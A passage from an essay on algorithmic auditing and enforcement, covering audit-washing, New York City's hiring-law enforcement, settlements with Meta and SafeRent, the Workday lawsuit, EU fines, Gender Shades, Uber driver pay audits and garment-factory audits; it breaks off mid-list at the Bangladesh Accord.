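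A weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it makes people less suspicious of a bad system. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, says an audit regime must settle who conducts the audit, what they examine, why and how to prevent this. Companies can get false assurance from an audit in several ways, which need different remedies.

Some audits let the company set its own standard. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to hire an outside assessor, who checks whether the company has met its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against it. A common external standard would make such an assessment harder to produce.

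A company can also respond to criticism with a real test result that doesn't answer it. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a test method used by the ACLU. Raji and colleagues object that this did not address the legal and ethical problems with how Clearview had collected its face images, which better measurements would not have solved.

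A company that controls publication has a third opportunity to distort an audit. According to Lam and colleagues, most audits of algorithms stay private, often because of confidentiality agreements. A company can then announce a favourable conclusion without letting anyone check it. Raji and colleagues argue that a client can distort even the work of a consultant it hired, and they cite conflicting accounts of the consulting company ORCAA's audit for the hiring vendor HireVue. A contract could give the auditor the right to publish the full findings and to correct the client's description of them.

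The German Marshall Fund also discusses the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors published an 89-page report in 2020 that called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The auditors embarrassed their client in public, so it seems unfair to call the audit a whitewash. But they had no agreed standard and no power to require changes, so Facebook could take credit for commissioning the audit and choose which findings to act on.

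### Accounting firms and the case for a profession

Large accounting and consulting firms already sell AI audits. *Auditing Work* reports that in 2023 the firms that audited companies under other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, were not conducting New York's bias audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) argues that such firms will shape what counts as an audit under the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Both laws leave important terms and methods open, so whoever conducts most of the audits will largely decide them in practice.

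Terzis and colleagues fear that these firms will turn an open-ended investigation of social harm into a standard procedure, repeated for many clients on a tight schedule. The firms may subcontract work to specialists, but the specialists would depend on a large firm with other business to protect. Auditors might spend most of their time checking whether a platform followed its own risk procedures, and very little checking whether its algorithms harm people. The paper bases this prediction on the laws, the firms' marketing and their submissions to public consultations, not on the results of audits.

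Professionalisation also has advantages. Accredited auditors would have to show that they understand statistics and discrimination law. A professional body could expel those who break its rules, and courts could hold them liable for false assurances. Large firms can survive the loss of a client more easily than a start-up that depends on three or four. Duflo and colleagues note that a market with a few well-known firms may reward a reputation for accuracy, but add that this has not kept reporting reliable in the US without regulatory oversight.

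Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and were subject to rotation rules, but they still filed false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them. A profession for auditing algorithms would therefore need rules on how auditors get work as well as on who qualifies. A professional body could keep a list of accredited auditors and assign them at random, at a fixed fee.

Accreditation should not be required of everyone who examines a system. Many important findings have come from journalists, academics and campaigners who would not have qualified for it or would not have applied. The Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a separate route by letting approved researchers obtain data from very large platforms to study the risks those platforms create. These researchers can work without being hired by the platform, but they depend on a regulator to approve their requests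 and make the platform comply.

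## How state enforcement turns audit findings into corrections

New York City's hiring law does not require employers to correct the bias that an audit finds. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer can therefore have a finding of bias on its website for a year without any official asking about it.

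### From a finding to a correction

A regulator usually has to complete six steps before a finding changes anything:

1. Detection. The regulator learns of a missing audit or a suspicious result from a complaint, an inspection or an outside auditor.
2. Notice. It tells the organisation what appears to be wrong and hears its answer.
3. Investigation. It obtains records, interviews staff and watches the tool at work.
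4. Penalty. The regulator, a tribunal or a court imposes a fine or awards compensation.
5. Order. The organisation has to make a specific change, or promises one in a settlement.
6. Follow-up. Someone checks that the organisation made the change and that it worked.

An applicant rejected by iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors, applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview, which amounts to a matched test of one person. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging, in Chien and colleagues' summary, that the recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 applicants, and agreed to new policies, training and several years of monitoring. The EEOC's task was unusually easy because the software applied an explicit age limit.

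### The argument from force

Many people conclude that audits need the state behind them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The auditee controls the evidence and gains from the system, for example through cheaper hiring.
2. It will audit honestly, publish and repair only when inaction costs more.
3. Private pressure, such as bad publicity or lost customers, rarely costs enough.
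4. Public power must therefore supply the rest of the cost.

The first premise fits most auditees, as New York's auditors found when they asked vendors for data. The second is false for some organisations, such as the maker of the health-risk tool, which worked with the researchers who had criticised it although no regulator had ordered it to. Whether the third is true depends on evidence, and may differ between a famous brand and an obscure vendor. The conclusion also assumes that the state will use its power competently, which it often does not.

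*Violence and the Word* (1986), by the legal scholar Robert Cover, argues that law depends on force. Cover observed that most convicted defendants walk quietly to prison, but only because they know that guards would otherwise drag them there. A judge's interpretation of a statute therefore differs from a critic's interpretation of a novel, because other officials are prepared to carry out the judge's interpretation. An audit finding that nobody will enforce is closer to the critic's interpretation, since the auditee can ignore it even if it is right.

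Cover was writing mainly about criminal punishment, which is much harsher than a fine for a missing audit. But officials can ultimately seize the assets of a company that refuses to pay. Cover also argued in *Nomos and Narrative* (1983) that communities such as religious groups create their own law without the state. A union or professional body might do the same for its members, but it would struggle to bind an employer that had never joined.

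Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should threaten force more often than they use it. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the base. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. Persuasion uses few resources and does not antagonise managers who meant to comply, and it works better when those managers know that penalties will follow if they refuse. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to have the regulator's information and the power to sue, so that a regulator could not quietly drop a case against a company it had grown close to.

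New York City has few ways to escalate sanctions against employers. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, and most employers hold no licence that the city could revoke for misusing a hiring tool. The city's lawyers can, however, ask a court to order compliance.

Enforcement can also improve audits by private firms. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares them with tax accounting. If the US tax authority keeps fining one accountant's clients, other people will avoid that accountant. An employer choosing a bias auditor gets no such warning, because nobody routinely inspects tools that auditors have passed. An auditor who clears a tool would not normally share the liability if a court later found that the tool discriminated.

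### When publishing pays

The second premise can take the form of a simple condition. A self-interested company audits and publishes when

*C* + *L* < *qF* + *R*

*C* is the cost of the audit and any repair, and *L* is the extra legal liability that disclosure creates. On the other side, *q* is the chance of a penalty for not disclosing, *F* is the size of that penalty, and *R* is the cost of private pressure on a company that publishes nothing.

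New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became the hiring law, sets the fine, *F*, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. It treats every day of use without an audit as a separate violation. At the maximum rates, a year of violations would cost $546,500. If the chance of a penalty is 5%, the expected cost is about $27,000.

Suppose that an audit costs $20,000 and that private pressure costs a silent employer $5,000. The expected cost of silence is then about $32,000. One employer's tool has similar selection rates for every group. A second employer's tool has an impact ratio of 0.6, and the employer's lawyers think that publishing this would add a 10% chance of a $300,000 claim, so *L* is $30,000. The second employer could remove the disparity for $15,000.

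| | Audit and repair (*C*) | Extra liability (*L*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair tool, published | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Biased tool, published without repair | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Biased tool, repaired and then published | $35,000 | $0 | $35,000 |

Only the employer with the fair tool publishes its audit. A weak penalty can thus make the public audits look reassuring because the worst results are missing. If *q* rises from 5% to 6%, silence costs nearly $38,000, and the employer with the biased tool does best by repairing it and then publishing. That employer publishes because of the fine, but it repairs the tool only to avoid a discrimination claim. Without discrimination law, it could publish the ratio of 0.6 and leave the tool unrepaired.

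Real penalties could be much smaller or larger than in this example. An employer that used its tool on only 60 days of the year would face at most about $90,000, or an expected $4,500 at a 5% chance of being penalized. But the law treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation. If a tribunal counted one violation per candidate, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 people could owe up to $1.5 million.

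In December 2025, New York State wrote disparate impact into its Human Rights Law, largely confirming what its courts already allowed. Hall warns in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that data from a bias audit could support a disparate-impact claim. Stronger discrimination law therefore gives employers a reason to repair a biased tool, but also a reason to hide evidence of the bias, which can defeat the law's purpose.

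Hall advises employers to consider audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep communications with its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit. DLA Piper similarly suggests a privileged review of existing audits. An employer that follows this advice may find and fix a disparity it would otherwise have avoided looking for, but applicants will not hear about it. A legislature could reduce *L* without encouraging secrecy by letting an employer cite an audit in its defence only if it had published the results and repaired the tool. Connecticut's law does part of this by letting courts consider anti-bias testing.

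### The Comptroller's review of New York City

The chance of a penalty was probably below 5% in the first two years of New York City's law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a critical review in December 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that it received only two in that period.

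Few complaints could have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never got through to it, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for a firm that sells audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. The department also asks people who complain to name the tool and its type. Applicants usually learn these details from the employer's notice, so those who never received one are the least able to report that it was missing.

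The department checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department also made little use of its formal enforcement workbook. Timko and Schmidt add that enforcement actions were rare and that the department did not check whether employers had fixed problems.

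If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6% of them in documents that were already public. If it inspected a tenth of covered employers each year and fined every violation it found, an employer in breach would face a 0.6% chance of a penalty at that detection rate. The expected penalty would be about $3,300 at the maximum fine. If inspectors could recognise 90% of violations, the chance would rise to 9% and the expected penalty to about $49,000. To get the same increase without improving its methods, the city would need fifteen times as many inspections, which is more than the number of employers.

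The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, since the department had hardly looked for violations and outsiders cannot tell which employers are required to have an audit. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track annual audits, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process to find violations without relying on complaints, or commit to investigating all 17 cases.

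### What has changed in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine to run DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Within weeks, DCWP announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. The deal included monthly reports, and one company agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). A court or tribunal also ordered an employment agency to pay DCWP $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution for charging jobseekers illegal fees.

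By October the department had a data research division. According to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, the division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. Analysts who can find underpayment in a platform's records could presumably also recognise a bias audit based on random numbers.

However, none of these cases concerned the hiring law, and Gibson Dunn's account of the department's early priorities does not mention it. That could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decisions as an area of scrutiny and advised companies to list their automated employment tools before the department contacted them.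 This advice suggests that the threat of enforcement already has some effect.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department that could take complaints and recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. The office would help with detection, the weakest step in the Comptroller's account.

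The department has improved after criticism before. In 2019 the New York City Comptroller, a different official from the state comptroller, criticised its enforcement of sick-leave law. A follow-up by the same office found better investigations and better tracking of fines. Tracking matters because uncollected fines are a weak deterrent. City Limits describes a case in which the city expected to recover little or nothing because the company had stopped operating. Small vendors may close rather than pay fines that large employers can afford.

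### Settlements that specify the correction

US cases against Meta and SafeRent show how a legal threat can lead a company to change its software. Outsiders detected the problem at Meta. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude Facebook users by race, and in 2019 academics found that the company's delivery system showed housing and job ads to skewed audiences even when advertisers had not asked for this. The federal housing department brought a charge against Facebook in March 2019, and the Justice Department sued and settled in June 2022.

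Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which Chien and colleagues note was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. The company's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, or that sum about every 30 seconds, so the penalty can hardly have changed its behaviour. The rest of the settlement was much more demanding. Meta had to stop using a tool that found audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it.

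The Justice Department announced numeric targets for Meta in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference between the eligible audience and the actual viewers had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if women made up half of the eligible audience, an advertisement would meet the 10% limit if they made up roughly 40% to 60% of its viewers. According to Liu, Meta reported to an independent reviewer every four months, under court oversight until June 2026.

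This settlement solved several problems that weaken New York's audits. The parties fixed the measure and the pass mark in advance, the reviewer checked the results repeatedly, and a judge could respond if Meta missed a target. But nearly a fifth of advertisements could miss the target for race, and an equal chance of seeing an advertisement for a home does not give people an equal chance of getting it. The oversight was also temporary, while the advertising system will keep changing.

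The tenants who sued SafeRent were private plaintiffs, but the Justice Department filed a statement supporting their interpretation of the law, and a federal judge let their main claims proceed. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It agreed to change its treatment of voucher holders and to have a third party validate any new screening score before use. No statute required SafeRent to have an audit, so this duty came from the settlement. But Liu points out that the validation happens only once, so it would not detect a disparity that appeared later.

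A regulator can also stop a company from using a system. After the Federal Trade Commission alleged that facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, especially women and people of colour, the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. An audit law that only requires companies to publish a ratio gives the regulator no comparable remedy.

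### Lawsuits by affected people

A private right of action lets affected people sue without waiting for an agency. New York City's hiring law does not clearly create a new one, but it preserves applicants' existing rights to go to court. The Workday case shows why such rights matter. Derek Mobley filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, and Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that the agency dismissed it in November 2022. If only the agency could have enforced the law, his case would have ended with that dismissal. Mobley sued in February 2023, and the EEOC supported his suit in 2024.

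Mobley's lawyers then had to show that applicants to many employers could sue together. Workday argued that its tools might work differently for each customer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument for the time being because using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could count as a unified policy. Suing together helps when individual losses are small, because 15,000 applicants with the same lawyers may be able to pay for an expert analysis of a hiring model that one rejected applicant could rarely afford.

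The May 2025 decision was the first of two steps. The court looks more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when the defendant usually asks it to break up the group (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday made that request in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and nearly 500 that did not.

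That comparison is less persuasive than it sounds because people join such a suit after employers reject or ignore them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software affected the outcome. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at employers with and without the features, but the lack of data on age prevents this. Workday's point about configuration is stronger, since a feature that an employer never switched on cannot have harmed its applicants.

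Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, and in June 2026 a federal judge called that argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court also refused that month to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. Workday told ITPro that the allegations are false.

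The parties next meet in court in March 2027, almost six years after Mobley's first complaint. Workday will have released many versions of its software in that time. Lawsuits can compensate people and deter companies, but they are slow to correct a tool that is still rejecting applicants. They also work best for large groups with a visible grievance, and an applicant who never learns that software scored them has little reason to call a lawyer.

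### Fines in the European Union

EU law allows much larger penalties. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is whichever is lower. For a vendor with a turnover of €8 billion, the maximum would be €240 million, so even a 1% chance of the full penalty would have an expected cost of €2.4 million. But the high-risk duties do not apply to hiring or credit tools until December 2027, so companies cannot be fined for breaching them before then.

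Data protection authorities can already fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the way its software rated riders and assigned them work. It gave the company 60 days to begin correcting the violations and another 90 days to finish its work on the algorithms. In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho a further €5 million, again over its treatment of riders' data. The first fine and order evidently did not resolve the problems, but the authority followed up, whereas New York City's department did not check whether employers had fixed theirs.

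The Digital Services Act ties commissioned audits more directly to corrections. A very large platform that receives anything other than a positive audit report has one month to state how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, so companies that obstruct outside auditors also risk fines. New York City could require a similar reply within one month at little cost, and an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would then at least have to say publicly what it planned to do.

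### The federal retreat in the United States

American enforcement now depends much more on states and private plaintiffs. The executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact cases a low priority and directed the attorney general and the head of the EEOC to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on the theory. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close the remaining charges based solely on disparate impact, leaving the affected workers to sue on their own.

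Supporters of this policy have reasons beyond saving companies money. The administration argues in the April order that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces by it, which is itself unequal treatment. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar point in 2009, writing that the disparate-impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales". Supporters also think it unfair to treat people as wrongdoers when nobody intended to discriminate, and worry that employers will abandon useful tests. In a December 2025 order, the administration objected that Colorado's original AI law might force models to give false results to avoid differences between groups.

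The concern about numbers is reasonable where a law treats one ratio as a pass mark, because an employer could raise its ratio by favouring applicants from one group without improving its tool. But employers can still defend practices that their business needs, and federal law has barred them from adjusting test scores by race since 1991. The objection about false results also applies to only some corrections. When the maker of the health-risk tool changed what the tool predicted, the scores reflected patients' needs more accurately and the racial disparity shrank.

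The deeper disagreement is whether an unjustified disparity is itself a wrong or only a reason to look for intentional discrimination. The answer determines most of what federal enforcement can do about decision-support systems. An agency that pursues only intent could still bring a case like the one against iTutorGroup, whose software applied an age limit. It would have trouble with a model that never receives an applicant's race but relies on proxies for it. New York City's law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios, which measure effects, and federal agencies now have instructions to disregard that kind of evidence.

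The order left in place the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991, and private plaintiffs can still rely on it. New York State and Illinois have also strengthened their own laws. A rejected applicant's chance of a correction therefore depends increasingly on where the job is and whether a lawyer will take the case. Cases that need a public agency's resources are the most at risk. The tenants who sued SafeRent had the Justice Department's support, and Meta's numeric targets came from a suit the department itself brought.

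### The cost of compliance

Companies also object to the cost of audit laws, which does fall unevenly. A $20,000 audit costs 20 cents per applicant for an employer with 100,000 applicants and $100 per applicant for one with 200. Different rules in each state add to the work. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) lists what Illinois's draft notice rules would require, even without an audit: annual notices to staff, further notices within 30 days of adopting or substantially updating a system, publication through several channels, and records kept for four years.

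High costs can make a law less effective. In the incentive condition, a higher *C* makes silence more attractive to employers and gives them another reason to claim that their tool is out of scope. Some might return to unaided human judgement, which is not obviously fairer. Brookings cites an analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years.

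These are good arguments against expensive requirements that reveal little, such as an annual audit of test data, but weaker ones against enforcement. A law that regulators rarely enforce burdens mainly the employers that obey it, while competitors that ignore it save the price of an audit and avoid the publicity. New York City already lets employers spread the cost through pooled audits. Because pooling can hide disparities, a city could limit it to small employers, inspect a random sample of them, and require separate audits from employers with enough applicants to give a reliable result. It could also scale fines to the number of applicants affected, so that a small shop would not face the same daily maximum as a national retailer.

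## What audits achieve without state enforcement

Publicity, organised workers and private contracts have all led companies to correct their systems, and some of the corrections were large. The argument from force is therefore too pessimistic in its premise that private pressure is rarely strong enough to make a company correct a system. But most of the successful campaigns also relied on some law for their data, their standard or a court that would enforce a company's promises.

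### Persuasion before civil-rights law

In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups in American towns ran "community self-surveys" of racial discrimination. Researchers trained residents to conduct the interviews, in person or by telephone. Vecchione and colleagues recount that civil-rights statutes did not yet protect the people concerned, so the groups depended on "persuasion and cooperation". Some met the organisations they had tested to discuss the results, but the groups could apply little pressure beyond embarrassment.

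In 1950 the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan sent matched Black and white diners to local restaurants, and the Black diners got clearly worse treatment in about 42% of them. The committee took the results to the restaurant trade. When it repeated the test in 1952, the figure was about 16%, according to the psychologist Claire Selltiz's account. The committee had no comparison area, so other changes in the city may explain part of the fall. New York State had banned discrimination in restaurants since the nineteenth century, so the committee was asking owners to obey an existing law, which is easier than asking them to accept a new standard.

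Housing audits gained legal force later. Congress banned racial discrimination in most housing in 1968, and in the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large in-person audits, which community groups and local researchers helped carry out. The audits showed widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy. In 1982 the Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* that a Black tester could sue a company that had falsely told her it had no vacancies, even though she had never meant to rent.

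Partnerships between researchers and communities became rarer over the same decades. Vecchione and colleagues explain that these partnerships took a lot of time and did little for researchers' careers, while social scientists increasingly expected large samples and tight statistical control. The newer studies produce better measurements, but many put no pressure on anyone. For instance, Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment did not name the employers, so no employer had to answer for the result.

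### Naming the companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini 2018) audited three face classifiers without a regulator's involvement and named the companies behind them: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

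This is some of the best evidence that naming a company works, but nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies' success was also less complete than Geiger and colleagues suggest, since IBM's system still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women.

The correction suited the companies because they could make it by retraining the software, which gave customers a more accurate product without ending a line of business. It took much more pressure to get them to give up sales to the police. In June 2020, during mass protests over police violence, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Even then, Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules.

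Results like these are unusual. Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of AI audits led to the outcomes the auditors wanted, and called such impact "fairly uncommon". They counted voluntary changes by companies as well as recalls, redesigns and new government rules, so their finding covers inaction by companies as well as regulators. An audit with no visible effect may still contribute to a later campaign. But Gender Shades became famous partly because it worked, so it is not a representative example of what publicity can do.

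Publicity puts the least pressure on a company when the people harmed are not its customers. Suppose a hiring vendor has 500 customers who each pay $40,000 a year, and a repair would cost $600,000. Ignoring an unfavorable audit would cost as much as the repair only if 15 of its 500 customers left for a year. Those customers are employers, who may be quite content with the tool, and the applicants it wrongly rejects cannot take their business elsewhere because they are not customers.

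### Uber drivers and their own records

Workers have more leverage than applicants because a company needs them every day. They can also pool what they know. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues audited Uber's pay system with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The audit covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024.

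Uber supplied the data in response to requests under British and EU privacy law, which lets people demand a copy of the records an organisation holds about them. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to make these requests for them. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, with no common trip number linking the passenger's fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers had to match the two by their timestamps.

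Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, 20% at first and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, where the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently. Binns and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after inflation, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
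| Hourly pay of 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The first two rows show why it matters who chooses the measure. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, and by that measure real pay fell by 3%. An employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a job is also work, and with waiting time included, pay fell by 14%. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which Uber's measure leaves out. Drivers at a workshop called the tribunal's version "the real line".

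The audit found that Uber's mean share of fares had stayed at 25%, as Uber maintained, but that Uber took a larger share of expensive fares. If Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the two rates average 25%, but it collects £15.50 of the £50, or 31%. The audit estimated that the money Uber kept after paying the driver was 38% higher per hour of driving than in 2020 to early 2022.

The design could not isolate the effect of the new pricing. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers complained of a recruitment drive. Only 258 of about 100,000 drivers volunteered, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to sign up. Still, of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

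The drivers' campaign has since gone to court. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange led a claim in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK. The claim alleges that Uber broke privacy law by using automated profiling to set pay and allocate work. The drivers want damages and an order to stop the practice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026). Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust offers to an individual driver's behaviour.

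Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes an earlier case, from 2023, which the same organisation won over Uber's automated dismissal of drivers. Uber said humans had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found those reviews merely symbolic. When Uber failed to comply, the court ordered €584,000 in penalties, with €4,000 more for each further day. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate notice, and Uber said it would appeal.

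The pay audit could be conducted without a regulator, but its data was obtained through state power, which is now also the drivers' main hope of a remedy. Binns and colleagues add that platforms often answered requests only after complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The link between findings and remedy is also weaker than in Gender Shades, because Uber would have to pay drivers more on every trip.

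### A Colorado union and a transparency law

American drivers mostly lack a comparable right to their records. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built with a Colorado union to measure how much of each fare Uber kept. The researchers first planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid, but drivers objected that a passenger's complaint could get them removed from the app. The researchers instead used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payroll records when a worker logs in through it. This made the audit possible without a privacy request but left the project dependent on another company's continued access.

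The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts held 76,625 usable rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber kept 30% of the fare on average, but the researchers had excluded rides on which it lost money, such as heavily discounted ones, so its overall share was somewhat lower. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% and thought 21% would be fair. The actual figure for those surveyed was 33%.

A transparency bill failed in Colorado in 2023, and some organisers blamed legislators' trust in the companies' internal figures. The next bill passed, and since February 2025 companies have had to show drivers and passengers, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on the company's share.

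Organisers credited FairFare with helping them negotiate the text of the law, but Calacci and colleagues say they cannot trace any phrase in it to their data. Their evidence of influence comes from one interview with two organisers, and a member of the research team worked part-time for the union. They also found that averages were less useful in the campaign than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more. Organisers looked for other data when the figures did not support their arguments. An auditor who works for a movement can therefore also face pressure to please the client, although a union has far less money to spend than a vendor.

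This campaign sought state enforcement from the start. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) expected the state's labour division to investigate complaints, with damages of up to $1,000 for an affected driver or passenger and fines of up to $100 per violation, and to waive most fines for companies that came into compliance. Uber sued three weeks before the rules took effect, arguing that they violated its right to free speech, and Colorado Politics (2025) reports that a federal judge refused to block them. The two sides settled in November 2025 on undisclosed terms (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law*, 2025).

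Unions can also win limits on software by contract. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and obtained restrictions on how Hollywood studios use generative AI. No agency ordered the studios to agree, but federal labour law protects the right to strike and makes the resulting contract enforceable.

### Factory audits before Rana Plaza

The longest record of voluntary audits comes from clothing factories. Starting in the 1990s, campaigns against sweatshops pushed Western brands to adopt codes of conduct for their suppliers and hire firms to check working conditions.

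The campaigns themselves sometimes had large effects. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared Indonesian factories before and after activists targeted suppliers of brands such as Nike in the 1990s. They found large real wage increases at the targeted plants and no significant loss of jobs, although profits fell and some smaller plants became more likely to close. The Indonesian government was also raising the minimum wage sharply at the time, partly under American pressure, so the activists could cite a legal standard.

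Routine audits achieved less. Richard Locke and colleagues examined Nike's records on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and reported in 2007 that conditions at almost 80% of them had stayed the same or worsened. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit or when they had inspected the same factory before. This fits the experiment in Gujarat, where plants that chose and paid their own auditors got flattering reports.

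In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory was certified under SA8000, a well-known labour standard. Seven months later the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100. Auditors had examined two of the clothing factories inside under a European business code, whose sponsor later said that these audits did not cover the building's structure.

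The day before the collapse, large cracks appeared in the walls. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but managers ordered the garment workers back in the next morning. None of the factories had a union. The workers could tell without an auditor that the building was dangerous, but they needed to be able to refuse to enter it without losing their pay.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Within about three weeks of the collapse, the first brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. It differed from earlier codes in several ways:

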